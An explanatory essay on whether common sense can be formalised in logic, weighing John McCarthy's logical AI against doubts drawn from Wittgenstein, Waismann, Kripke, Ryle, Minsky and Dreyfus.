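# Can common sense be written in logic? Wittgenstein, other doubting philosophers, and the replies from artificial intelligence

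## What is the dispute about, and what would it take to formalise common sense?

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about everyday objects, actions and people: a dropped egg breaks, a person who has left the room is no longer in it, a shop clerk expects money for the goods. Formalising this knowledge means stating it as sentences in a precise language with fixed rules for deriving further sentences. Logical AI, a school of artificial intelligence (AI) research founded by the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, has tried since the late 1950s to give machines common sense in this way. Several philosophers argued that the attempt must fail, or have been read as arguing this.

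McCarthy replied to the doubting philosophers in one paragraph of a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1989, in a copy dated 1990). He wrote that some important philosophers had claimed either that nobody can formalise commonsense knowledge or that mathematical logic is the wrong way to do it. He named one of them, Ludwig Wittgenstein, but cited none of his works. McCarthy granted that such views can sound plausible, but wrote that it is "much less easy to make a case for them" that is careful and well supported.

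McCarthy gave three explanations of why the negative view sounds plausible. The first is that the critics' examples rely on poorly chosen predicates, the words for properties and relations that a formal language starts from. A program that stacks toy blocks may have only the relation "x is on y", for instance, and so cannot express that one block lies partly on another. A critic who points this out has found a gap in the vocabulary, which a richer vocabulary can fill. The second is that the critics considered only logic in which conclusions are permanent. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can make one withdraw an earlier conclusion. If someone hires you to build a bird cage, you conclude that it should have a top, but you drop that conclusion on hearing that the bird is a penguin. The third is that logicians may not yet have discovered all the tools needed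 to formalise common sense. This is the weakest explanation, because nobody can check it against an example.

McCarthy admitted that he had not answered the full range of the critics' arguments, writing "I haven't the time or the scholarship" to do so. In his January 1988 notes for the paper, *Logical Problems Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, the name "Wittgenstein" appears on a line by itself, with no argument. His August 1988 draft was harsher than the published version, saying that such philosophers had "mistakenly claimed" that formalisation was impossible or logic unsuitable. The draft of 1 January 1989 kept the word "mistakenly", but the draft of 9 January dropped it and added the sentence about how hard the case is to make. That draft's header refers to comments from Richmond Thomason, the philosopher who edited the collection, so Thomason may have prompted the change. The published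 version makes the weaker claim that the philosophers have not proved their point, which McCarthy could make without refuting them.

He did think their objections could be useful. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had written that computers could not have "ambiguity tolerance", but had not explained the term much. McCarthy replied that nonmonotonic reasoning made it possible to define some forms of it. A program can assume by default that a phrase is unambiguous, detect when this leads to a contradiction, and then split the concept in two.

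Philosophers and AI researchers have seldom engaged with each other on this question. In *Remarks on "Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense," by John McCarthy* (2007), Thomason recalled that he had compiled the collection to acquaint philosophers with this research, and wrote that "philosophers are still ignoring this work".

### What commonsense knowledge includes

McCarthy defined commonsense knowledge by a list that includes the basic facts about events, including actions, and their effects; about material objects and their properties; about knowledge and how people obtain it; and about beliefs and desires. Much of this knowledge is partial. A three-year-old knows that a shop clerk will take money and let the customer leave with the goods, and will object if the customer leaves without paying. The child does not know what an employee is, or that the clerk is one.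 A suitable formal language has to be able to express what the child knows without adding what the child does not know. A language that could record the position and velocity of every particle in a gas would not help, since nobody has that information.

McCarthy gave three reasons why the sciences, although already precise, cannot replace common sense in a machine.

The first is that every scientific theory is embedded in common sense. The formula d = ½gt² gives the distance a body falls in a given time, but nothing in it identifies d as a distance or g as the acceleration due to gravity. To use it, a machine needs a longer sentence: if someone drops an object from height h, and d is less than h, then there is a later situation, t seconds on, in which the object is at height h − d. The concepts of dropping, height and "later" all come from outside the formula, and so do its exceptions. In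 his notes *Common sense reasoning is not natural language reasoning* (1983), McCarthy observes that physicists leave conditions such as negligible air resistance to the English text around their equations. He thought this would not work for common sense, because tidy, closed subjects cover too little of it.

His second reason is that people in daily life, unlike physicists, cannot decide in advance which features of the world are relevant. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, described a woman buying dinner who remembers that her son, due on an afternoon flight, likes steak. She decides to check whether the plane is on time, and for that she needs knowledge about airlines and telephone numbers, which no theory of shopping would include.

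Finally, the thinking that produces a theory is itself commonsense. Mathematicians invented the concept of a group to make precise some parallels they had seen only vaguely, rather than deducing it within an existing theory.

### One sentence in first-order logic

The language McCarthy mostly had in mind is first-order logic, the standard modern logic, which has names, predicates and symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". One of his own examples serves to introduce it. Take the sentence "A container is sterile if and only if every bacterium in it is dead." In symbols:

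∀x (sterile(x) ↔ ∀y ((bacterium(y) ∧ in(y, x)) → dead(y)))

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| ∀x | for every thing x |
| sterile(x) | x is sterile |
| ↔ | if and only if |
| ∀y | for every thing y |
| bacterium(y) | y is a bacterium |
| ∧ | and |
| in(y, x) | y is in x |
| → | if the part before holds, so does the part after |
| dead(y) | y is dead |

The letters x and y stand for anything at all, so the restriction to containers goes without saying here. McCarthy added two more general sentences and one particular fact, about a container named a:

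- ∀x ∀y ((hot(x) ∧ in(y, x)) → hot(y)): whatever is in a hot thing is hot.
- ∀y ((bacterium(y) ∧ hot(y)) → dead(y)): a hot bacterium is dead.
- hot(a): container a is hot.

From these it follows that a is sterile. Let y be any bacterium in a. Since a is hot and y is in it, y is hot. Since y is a hot bacterium, y is dead. The argument uses nothing else about y, so every bacterium in a is dead, and by the opening sentence a is sterile. Each step applies a fixed rule to the form of the sentences, so a machine can carry it out without using the meaning of "bacterium".

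The word "every" matters because it lets the proof cover any number of bacteria without listing them. McCarthy contrasted the proof with a short program in Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted part of logic. He gave the program two containers and four bacteria, each with its own name, and it correctly answered which container was sterile, but only by going through the bacteria one at a time.

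In his January 1988 notes, McCarthy writes that Gottfried Leibniz in the seventeenth century, and George Boole and Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth, all hoped to bring commonsense knowledge within the reach of mathematical logic. He adds that the great successes came in the foundations of mathematics instead, and that some people concluded that logic was good for nothing else. Thomason, by contrast, emphasises mathematics in his history, describing modern logic as created for mathematical reasoning from the start and Frege's project as an attempt to formalise mathematics.

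### Four levels of the use of logic

A proof about a can of bacteria is still far from common sense. McCarthy distinguished four levels at which a machine can use logic, and he considered only the fourth the real goal.

At level one the machine contains no logical sentences. People may still find it useful to ascribe beliefs to it, as when they say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the belief is only a way of describing the machine's state.

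Level-two programs store sentences in memory and draw conclusions from them with special-purpose procedures. Many of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's skill, worked like this. Their designers restricted them for speed and to get only the conclusions they expected, but as a result, adding a true sentence could spoil the program. McCarthy later gave MYCIN as an example of a system with such narrow limits. The vocabulary of this medical program covered diseases, symptoms and drugs but not patients or events in time, so a doctor could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

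Level three uses first-order logic and genuine deduction. Programmers used it less in practice because the programs tended to produce many useless conclusions before reaching the one they wanted. The programs' axioms, the sentences they began from, were also true only for the task at hand, so one program could seldom use another's facts. In the sterile can example, "A hot bacterium is dead" may be adequate for a cannery, but it is false of the bacteria that live in hot springs, and "hot" has no fixed temperature.

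At level four the sentences would state general facts about the world, and any program could use them for any purpose. Whoever supplied a fact would not need to know how the program worked or what the fact would be used for, just as a person can tell a stranger that the bridge is closed without knowing where the stranger is going. McCarthy set out this ambition in 1959, when he proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve just by telling it things. Thirty years later he wrote that this level was "still a goal", and he called the usual method of changing a program's contents by hand "education by brain surgery".

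### Three doubts, and what would refute them

The dispute is about level four. A critic can accept the axioms about the can, since they serve one narrow purpose, and still deny that anyone will write down common sense in general. That denial can mean three things, and different evidence would count against each. McCarthy had already divided the work in a similar way in his notes *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (1982), where one task is to express what everyone knows as logical sentences and another is to express the methods by which people draw conclusions from it.

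**The doubt about statement** is the claim that some commonsense knowledge cannot be put into sentences. Know-how, the ability to do something, is the natural candidate. McCarthy's own paper contains a good test case, a theory of skiing of the kind an instructor might use. It treats the skier as a stick figure with movable joints and covers the consequences of moving them, but not what makes them move. It therefore supports statements like "If he had bent his knees more, he wouldn't have fallen". McCarthy offered it as an example of a useful partial theory, and he suspected that people despair of formalisation because they demand complete ones. A critic can accept all of this and reply that the skill lies in what the theory leaves out, how the skier makes the joints move.

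To refute this doubt, someone would have to write the sentences for cases that critics consider impossible and show that a reasoner using them can do what a person with the knowledge does. Each success would settle one case, and the critic could bring another. McCarthy's general arguments do not remove the need for this work. In 2006 he proposed that anything that can be expressed can be expressed in first-order logic, given suitable predicates and functions, and he compared this to Alan Turing's thesis that one simple kind of machine can compute whatever any machine can. The proposal may well be right, but it covers only what people can express in some language, and the doubt concerns what they cannot. The same limit applies to his remark in the 1989 paper that whoever presents a commonsense problem well is well on the way to formalising it.

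Those who held **the doubt about inference** accepted that people can state common-sense knowledge, but denied that logical derivation is the right model of reasoning with it. Some were AI researchers. A preliminary version of McCarthy's article *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1988) mentions Drew McDermott, who had worked on nonmonotonic logic and had become discouraged about the use of logic in AI. A system with explicit rules would refute this doubt if it drew the conclusions people draw and withdrew them when people would, even in situations nobody had prepared it for, without getting stuck in useless deductions.

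By 2006 McCarthy had conceded part of the point, writing that deduction is insufficient, that common sense also needs nonmonotonic reasoning, and that people reach some obvious conclusions by mental simulation. So the disagreement depends partly on what counts as logic. If every failure only shows that logic needs another extension, no failure can count against the programme, and critics may fairly ask which extensions would still be logic.

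**The doubt about scale** is the most practical. It grants that common sense could be formalised in principle, but holds that the task is too large or too open-ended to carry out. The obvious way to refute it is to build the database, though it would be unfair to demand a complete one. McCarthy (1988) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophical Logic* that "there is no ultimate common sense database", because there will always be room for refinement. He asked instead that a formalism be "elaboration tolerant", meaning that a new phenomenon should not force its builders to start again. A fairer test is therefore whether new programs can use the facts already in the database, and whether each new subject requires only a modest number of added sentences. Thomason, who was sympathetic, warned that a change of scale can force a fundamental change of approach, so success with small examples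 is weak evidence. Failure is somewhat ambiguous too, since a large project can fail through bad design or lack of money.

The three doubts are distinct from the claim that no machine can have common sense. In a draft of December 1988, McCarthy complained that he could not tell whether some critics of AI were predicting what robots would be unable to do or only objecting to the words people would use to describe what robots did. In his 2006 paper, he listed as separate assumptions that AI is possible and that common sense can be expressed in logic, and he wrote of the rival approach of imitating the brain, "It may also work." A machine that learned common sense from examples, without using any logical sentences, would refute the claim about machines but would not answer the three doubts. A philosopher could also accept a full formalisation and still deny that a computer running it had any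 common sense, arguing that the computer was only rearranging symbols.

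## Why did Wittgenstein give up the logical analysis of everyday language?

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the only philosopher McCarthy named, at first had more faith in logic than McCarthy ever did. He went to Cambridge in 1911 to work with Bertrand Russell, and in 1921 he published *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which held that every meaningful sentence has an exact logical structure. He began to retract this view in 1929, and by 1945, when he prepared the final manuscript of *Philosophical Investigations*, he was using the *Tractatus* as an example of the mistake. His reasons for changing his mind are the obvious place to look for the careful argument that McCarthy could not find.

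### The picture in the *Tractatus*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002), the early Wittgenstein took the world to consist of facts, the most basic of which are combinations of simple objects, which have no parts. An elementary sentence pictures one possible combination. Each name in it stands for an object, and the names are arranged in the same way as the objects. Every other meaningful sentence is a truth-function of elementary ones, so whether it is true depends only on which of them are true, just as "p and q" is true only when p and q are both true. Everyday sentences do not appear to have this structure, but Wittgenstein held that analysis could replace any statement about a complex thing with statements about its parts, until only names of simple objects were left.

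The scheme also required elementary sentences to be independent, so that none could rule out another. For any three elementary sentences, all 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false are therefore possible. If two sentences cannot both be true, at least one of them must be complex, and a full analysis would uncover a contradiction between them.

Logical AI assumes much less than the *Tractatus* does. In McCarthy's example of the sterile can, "hot" and "dead" do not name simple objects, and they are not independent, since one of his axioms connects them. His proof would therefore still hold if the whole *Tractatus* were refuted.

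### Red and blue in the same place

"This point is red" and "this point is blue" cannot both be true of the same point in a person's field of vision at the same time. According to the *Tractatus*, analysis should reveal a hidden contradiction between them. In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), Wittgenstein explained why he no longer expected to find one.

Wittgenstein had hoped to analyse a shade of colour into units. A full description of a red point would list its units of red and add "and nothing else", as one might list the coins and keys in a pocket, and "nothing else" would exclude blue. But there is no workable way to list the units. Let E(b) mean that a thing E has one unit of brightness. If two units are written "E(b) and E(b)", the repetition adds nothing, so a thing with two units is described the same way as a thing with one. If the units differ, and two units are written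 "E(b′) and E(b″)", one can ask whether a thing with a single unit has b′ or b″, which is absurd. Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed any further, and that numbers must therefore occur inside elementary sentences. But such statements exclude one another. If it is eighty degrees outside, it is not also ninety, so elementary sentences are not independent.

The usual table for "and" shows where the logic goes wrong:

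| This point is red | This point is blue | Both |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

The first row describes something impossible. Writing "false" at the end of it would make the combined sentence an ordinary contradiction, but the table would still list "red and blue together" among the possibilities. Wittgenstein wanted to remove the row. He compared the case to a chair with room for one person, where Brown and Jones cannot both sit. Ometiţă describes the result as a conception of impossibility without formal contradiction. The drawback is that the rules for "and" no longer determine which rows a table has. That depends on what the sentences are about, and Wittgenstein admitted that nobody could state the necessary rules before completing an analysis of the phenomena.

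He was soon dissatisfied with this too. According to the editors' note to the Polish translation, Wittgenstein (1997), *Kilka uwag o formie logicznej*, he spoke about a different subject at the meeting for which he had written the paper, and later called the paper worthless. He dropped the theory of elementary sentences the following year. Commentators usually treat the colour problem as the fault that made the *Tractatus* fail, although Hay argues in a thesis that Wittgenstein knew of the problem when he wrote the book and had a response to it.

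The colour problem is minor for someone building a knowledge base. First-order logic allows the expression colour(p, t), for the colour of point p at time t, and a function has only one value. If colour(p, t) = red and colour(p, t) = blue, then red = blue, which contradicts the axiom red ≠ blue. But somebody has to supply that axiom, and ten colours need 45 of them, one for each pair. A general convention that different names stand for different things would cover them all, but it would wrongly stop a crimson point from being red. The problem therefore shows that logical form alone doesn't contain every necessary connection. It doesn't support the doubt about statement or the doubt about inference, and if anything it favours McCarthy's practice of writing the connections down.

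### The parts of a chair

Wittgenstein (1953) later attacked the idea of a final analysis in *Philosophical Investigations*. In section 47 he asked whether the simple parts of a chair are the pieces of wood, the molecules or the atoms. "Simple" means "not composite", and things can be composite in many senses. A chessboard can be described as 32 white and 32 black squares or, equally well, as two colours and a grid. The question of what a thing's simple parts are therefore has no answer until someone specifies which sense of "composite" is meant.

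He added that an analysed sentence is not always the better one. An order to bring the broomstick and the brush attached to it achieves the same thing as an order to bring the broom, but this does not show that the shorter order had two hidden parts. Wittgenstein suggested that people who could give only the longer order would miss an aspect of the matter.

McCarthy could accept all of this, since a name in first-order logic can stand for a whole can or a whole chair. But the argument is a problem for level four, where any program could use any fact for any purpose. A removal firm's program would treat the chair as one item, a joiner's as a seat, legs and joints, and a fire inspector's as an amount of wood and foam. For the three programs to share their facts, someone must also write sentences that connect the descriptions. This gives some support to the doubt about scale but none to the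 doubt about statement, because each description is easy enough to state.

### Games and family resemblance

Sections 65 to 71 are about definitions. Wittgenstein told his readers to look at the things they call games and see whether they all have something in common. Many games have winners and losers, but patience is a card game for one player, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but lack most of the other features. He called these overlapping similarities family resemblances, because members of a family may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without all having any one feature in common. He also compared the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

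One reply to Wittgenstein is that games do have something in common, because each has at least one feature from a long list. He dismissed this as playing with words. Another reply comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein answered that "Stay roughly here", said while pointing, is a perfectly good instruction. People can draw a boundary for a special purpose, such as defining a pace as 75 centimetres, but they could measure in paces before that. His argument requires only that people use the word "game" competently without a definition, even if it could be defined.

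Wittgenstein rejected the idea that people know what a game is but cannot say it. In section 75 he suggested that the explanations he could give expressed his knowledge completely. He could describe various games, show how to construct others by analogy, and mention things he would hardly call games. The sound of a clarinet is a better candidate for knowledge that is hard to put into words. He mentioned it in section 78, alongside the height of Mont Blanc and the use of the word "game", but did not develop it into an argument about what sentences can express.

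### Axioms without definitions

The lack of a definition does not prevent anyone from writing axioms. McCarthy's sentence about sterile containers had the form "if and only if", so it defined "sterile". Logic also allows sentences that run in one direction:

- ∀x (chess(x) → game(x)): all chess is a game.
- ∀x (patience(x) → (game(x) ∧ oneplayer(x))): patience is a game for one player.
- ∀x (game(x) → activity(x)): every game is an activity.

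A machine can derive from these that chess is an activity. It can't derive whether what the child is doing with the ball is a game, which fits Wittgenstein's remark that nobody has drawn the boundary. McCarthy was comfortable working this way. *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024) cites a 1994 paper in which McCarthy and Saša Buvač expected to write useful axioms for their technical term "context" but no "if and only if" definition.

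The fit is imperfect because in first-order logic it is a theorem that the child's activity either is or is not a game, as though there were a boundary that nobody had yet found. This seems harmless for most practical reasoning.

Family resemblance causes more trouble for the content of the axioms. Sentences that are true of every game tend to be uninformative, like the third one above. It is more useful to know that games usually have rules and that players usually want to win. A logic whose conclusions are permanent has to leave such facts out or misstate them as universal truths. This supports a limited form of the doubt about inference, which McCarthy had already conceded when he called for nonmonotonic reasoning.

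### Minsky's frames

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up family resemblance and drew a different lesson from it. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) proposed that people deal with a new situation by retrieving a "frame" from memory, a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a living room or a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame contain what is always true of the situation. Below these are slots for details, which normally hold default values that better-fitting facts can easily replace. A frame for chairs might have "four" in the slot for legs. A program using it would assume that a chair had four legs, but given a chair on a single column, it would change the number and still classify the object as a chair. If too little fits, the program follows links between frames to find a replacement, such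 as a frame for stools.

Penco reports that Minsky used Wittgenstein's network of resemblances to explain why people feel they know what a chair or a game is, even when they cannot define it with a short formal rule.

Frames are a reply to the doubt that common sense can be stated, since everything in them is explicit, but they are not a defence of logic. Minsky argued that traditional logic handles realistic problems badly because it is poorly suited to approximate solutions, and he thought that defaults often made words like "all" and "some" unnecessary. He believed that common sense could be written down but that logical deduction was the wrong way to use it. McCarthy preferred to keep logic and add defaults to it.

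It is hard to say how complete this reply was, because Minsky offered only a sketch. He wrote that he had raised more questions in the paper than he had answered, and that he often proposed structures without specifying the processes that would use them. The difficult case is a new game that resembles the old ones in a way that nobody provided a slot for. A competent speaker can extend the word "game" to it by analogy. Minsky proposed that the system would adapt the best frame it had and store the result, but to do this it would already need some way to judge which frame is best.

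### The chair that disappears

In section 80 Wittgenstein imagined saying "There is a chair over there", going to fetch it, and seeing it vanish. The chair seems to have been an illusion, but a few seconds later it is back and he can touch it, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then the chair disappears again. He asked whether his readers had rules ready to decide if such a thing is still a chair, and whether they missed those rules when they used the word "chair".

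The philosopher Friedrich Waismann developed this thought under the name "open texture". His German term means "porosity of concepts", and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits William Kneale with the English version. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises the idea as the claim that no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. Waismann asked, for example, what to call a creature that passed every test for being a cat and later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Waismann published before the *Investigations* appeared, but Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, shows that he had access to drafts and based a key example closely on one of Wittgenstein's. Ben-Yami prefers Wittgenstein's version, because Waismann did not properly separate questions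 about meaning from questions about knowledge and seemed to think that only definitions can draw boundaries.

Suppose a knowledge base contains the axiom that solid objects do not vanish, and then receives a report that this chair vanished. In standard first-order logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the system would be useless until someone repaired it. A nonmonotonic system could treat the axiom as a default and suspend it. It still could not settle whether the thing was a chair, but people cannot either. If common sense contains no answer, a formalisation of it does not fail by lacking one, so on this point the example helps McCarthy.

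Open texture rules out a set of rules that covers every case in advance. McCarthy did not promise one, since he denied that there could be an ultimate database of common sense. Wittgenstein warned against treating every imaginable gap as a real defect. Someone could wonder, before opening the front door, whether an abyss had opened behind it, but that does not make the rest of us doubt what is there. For him, a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, and by that standard the cannery's axioms are in order too. The standard is harder to apply at level four, because whoever supplies a fact there does not know what purpose it will serve.

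When an odd case does come up, people find something to say about it and often agree. A critic can ask what guides them if no rule does, and whether more rules would help, and the example does not settle either question.

### Comparing language with a calculus

In section 81, the passage closest to McCarthy's concerns, Wittgenstein wrote that philosophers often compare the use of words with calculi that have fixed rules, but cannot say that someone who uses language *must* be playing such a game. He admitted that he had once believed that anyone who utters a sentence and understands it is calculating according to definite rules. In section 83 he pictured people playing with a ball in a field, starting various games, leaving some unfinished, and chasing one another in between. An observer then insists that they were following definite rules at every throw. One could invent rules to fit everything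 they did, but nothing they did requires such rules.

This is the most general form of the doubt about inference. It is persuasive as a point about people but has less force against a machine. For McCarthy's purposes, it does not matter whether human speakers calculate unconsciously, just as a pocket calculator does not have to add the way a child does. In the same section, Wittgenstein allows that people can construct "ideal languages", though he disliked the word "ideal" because it suggests that such languages are better than ordinary ones.

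In section 107, Wittgenstein explained where his earlier thinking had gone wrong. He had believed that logic must have a "crystalline purity", and that this perfect order must lie hidden in even the vaguest everyday sentence. Looking back, he saw that he had brought this purity to the investigation as a requirement rather than discovered it there. He compared the result to being on slippery ice, where the lack of friction makes conditions ideal in one sense but also makes it impossible to walk.

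McCarthy did not assume a hidden order of this kind. But if researchers respond to every failure by extending the logic again, they are treating "logic can express common sense" as a requirement in the same sense. An extension that also handled cases its designers had not planned for would be evidence that the claim is true.

### Was McCarthy's attribution fair?

McCarthy attributed claims about formalising common sense and about mathematical logic to Wittgenstein, but neither appears in the *Investigations* in that form. Wittgenstein was writing about philosophers who analyse language to solve philosophical problems. He thought they should advance no theories and leave the actual use of language as it is. They should also leave mathematical logic alone, since he regarded its problems as problems of mathematics like any others. In section 132 he accepted that reforming language for particular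 practical purposes "may well be possible", but added that these were not the cases he was dealing with. He died in 1951, eight years before McCarthy proposed the advice taker.

His late manuscripts support the attribution better. Sunday Grève (2017), in *Logic*, quotes a 1948 remark that Aristotelian logic deals with only "a very small part of the logic of our language". Such a logic excludes contradictions, but "Yes and no" can be a sensible reply to "Do you love me?". Wittgenstein comes close here to saying that formal logic is unsuitable for much of everyday speech. Sunday Grève does not conclude that Wittgenstein abandoned logic, however. He reads Wittgenstein's language games (uses of words taken together with the activities they belong to) as a new kind of logic for philosophy, which worked by comparing cases.

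Readers who have connected Wittgenstein with AI disagree about him in a similar way, and Penco divides them into antagonists and compatibilists. Dreyfus, one of the antagonists, argued that nobody can program what Wittgenstein called a "form of life". The phrase means roughly a shared way of living within which words have their use. In effect, Dreyfus read Wittgenstein as denying that there could be a theory of the everyday world. This reading goes beyond section 109, where Wittgenstein bans theories from philosophy. That ban does not imply that nobody can write down what people know about chairs.

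Penco sides with the compatibilists. He points out that McCarthy's later work on contexts is much like Wittgenstein's view of language games, because it divides knowledge into many local theories, each with its own axioms and rules, with no universal theory above them. He also compares SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early-1970s program that obeyed typed orders about toy blocks, with the builders in the *Investigations*, whose whole language consists of calls for building stones. He acknowledges that the programmers wanted working systems, whereas Wittgenstein wanted to clear up misunderstandings.

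These parallels are good evidence that Wittgenstein did not oppose AI as such. They are weaker evidence about his view of logical AI, because some of the compatibilists Penco lists admire him as a forerunner of chatbots, which learn from text and need no axioms. Wittgenstein did reject the idea, which a logician of common sense might assume, that everyday sentences already have an exact logical form that someone could uncover. He allowed that people can construct a precise language for a particular purpose. McCarthy wanted a precise language that would serve all purposes, and Wittgenstein made no claim about whether anyone could build one.

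## Can rules alone fix how they are to be applied?

Even a precise language built for one purpose depends on people or machines applying its rules as the builder intended. In sections 185 to 242 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what makes one way of applying a rule correct and another incorrect. Critics of AI later used his discussion to object to formalised common sense. They argued that if every rule needs another rule for applying it, no collection of rules, however long, is enough to act on.

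### The pupil who adds two

In section 185, a teacher has taught a pupil to write number series on orders such as "add 1" and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "add 2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Showing him the earlier examples again does not help, because they fit his understanding of the order as well as the teacher's. Wittgenstein suggested that this pupil naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand an order to start with steps of 2 and make the steps larger by 2 at each new thousand.

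The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But he probably did not think of that step when he gave the order, and he cannot have thought of every later one. He could say instead that he meant the pupil always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. That instruction is another rule, though, and the pupil can take it in an unexpected way too.

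An example in section 86 is closer to computing. A builder's assistant works from a table with written signs in the left column and pictures of building stones in the right. He has learned to read straight across, but someone else might read diagonally and fetch the wrong stone. The builder could add arrows to show how to read the table, but people can misread arrows too.

Wittgenstein stated the resulting paradox in section 201. If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, so nothing counts as following or breaking the rule. He thought this conclusion came from a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation". People show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. They acquire it through examples, practice and correction, and if repeatedly asked to justify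 a step, they soon run out of reasons and simply act. Mathematicians do not quarrel over whether somebody has followed a rule, and Wittgenstein considered this agreement part of the framework on which language rests.

In section 189, Wittgenstein allowed that the order "add 3" completely determines every number for people trained to take the same step at the same point. He denied only that the formula does this by itself. Training was only part of his explanation. It can explain what causes a walker to turn right at a signpost, but he held that the walker is going by the signpost only if there is a custom of using signposts.

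### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the paradox its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out, concerns someone who has only ever added small numbers, say numbers below 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because in the past she meant a different function by it. Kripke called this function quus and wrote it with the sign ⊕:

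- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Problem | Answer by plus | Answer by quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

All her earlier answers fit both columns, so the sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he does not doubt her memory.

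She might say she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5.

A more promising answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this. First, human dispositions are finite. She would die before taking in some very long numbers, and a function could differ from plus only for those. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith, who always forgets to carry, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understood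 it, and she could never be wrong. Third, a disposition concerns what someone will answer and doesn't settle what she should answer, as meaning plus does.

Kripke concluded, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands. His "sceptical solution" still lets members of a community say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough. A common objection is that this solution relies on facts about whether people comply with the community's standard for saying what Jones means, and there can be no such facts if there are none about whether anyone complies with a rule.

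Many readers of Wittgenstein reject Kripke's interpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Baker and Hacker, McGinn and Cavell among them. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the paradox and looks for a way to live with it. On a reading that stresses practice and training, Wittgenstein rejects the assumption behind the paradox, that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. Section 201 favours the second reading, since Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding in the paragraph after he states it. Kripke himself said that he was presenting the argument as it had struck him, and that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his formulations.

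The choice between these readings affects what the argument implies about machines. On Kripke's version, nothing inside a single reasoner, whether a person or a computer, settles what that reasoner means. On the other reading, people do follow rules, because they share a practice, and a critic can ask whether a computer shares it.

### Regresses in logic and in action

Lewis Carroll had found a regress within logic long before, in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, on the strength of two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore gets him to accept a third premise, C, and then needs a fourth, D:

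- C: if A and B are true, Z must be true.
- D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers, and the list grows without ever reaching the conclusion, Z. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise is no substitute for doing so. A rule of inference is therefore not just another premise. In McCarthy's proof about the sterile can, the reasoner likewise has to take the step from "y is a hot bacterium" and "hot bacteria are dead" to "y is dead", and adding an axiom would not replace that step.

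The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a parallel argument about action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the view that people act intelligently only by first considering a rule and then carrying it out. A person can consider rules well or badly, and one way to do it badly is to pick a rule that does not suit the case. If considering a rule well required considering another rule first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing that certain statements are true.

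This is good evidence that people can act intelligently without consulting statements, but it is weaker than it may appear as evidence that their knowledge can't be stated. For example, someone watching a cook make a sauce without a recipe can still write the recipe down.

### From plants to leaves

Critics of AI applied the regress to the rules in a program. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a set of class notes on Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, gives a short version of the argument and credits it to Wittgenstein. The argument is a reply to researchers who hope to handle context by writing more rules that spell out its influence. Suppose a program has a rule for recognising plants that mentions leaves, bark, green and oval. It then needs rules for recognising leaves and bark, which will mention further features. The process has to stop at features that the program recognises without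 a rule. But if the program can recognise those features without a rule, it could presumably recognise plants without one too.

The regress is sound, but the closing question proves little. A botanist may recognise a petal at sight and still identify the species with a written key that tells her to count the petals. Some recognition must be direct, but it doesn't follow that recognising a plant species is. Dreyfus had further reasons, taken mostly from Martin Heidegger, for thinking that everyday skill works without rules.

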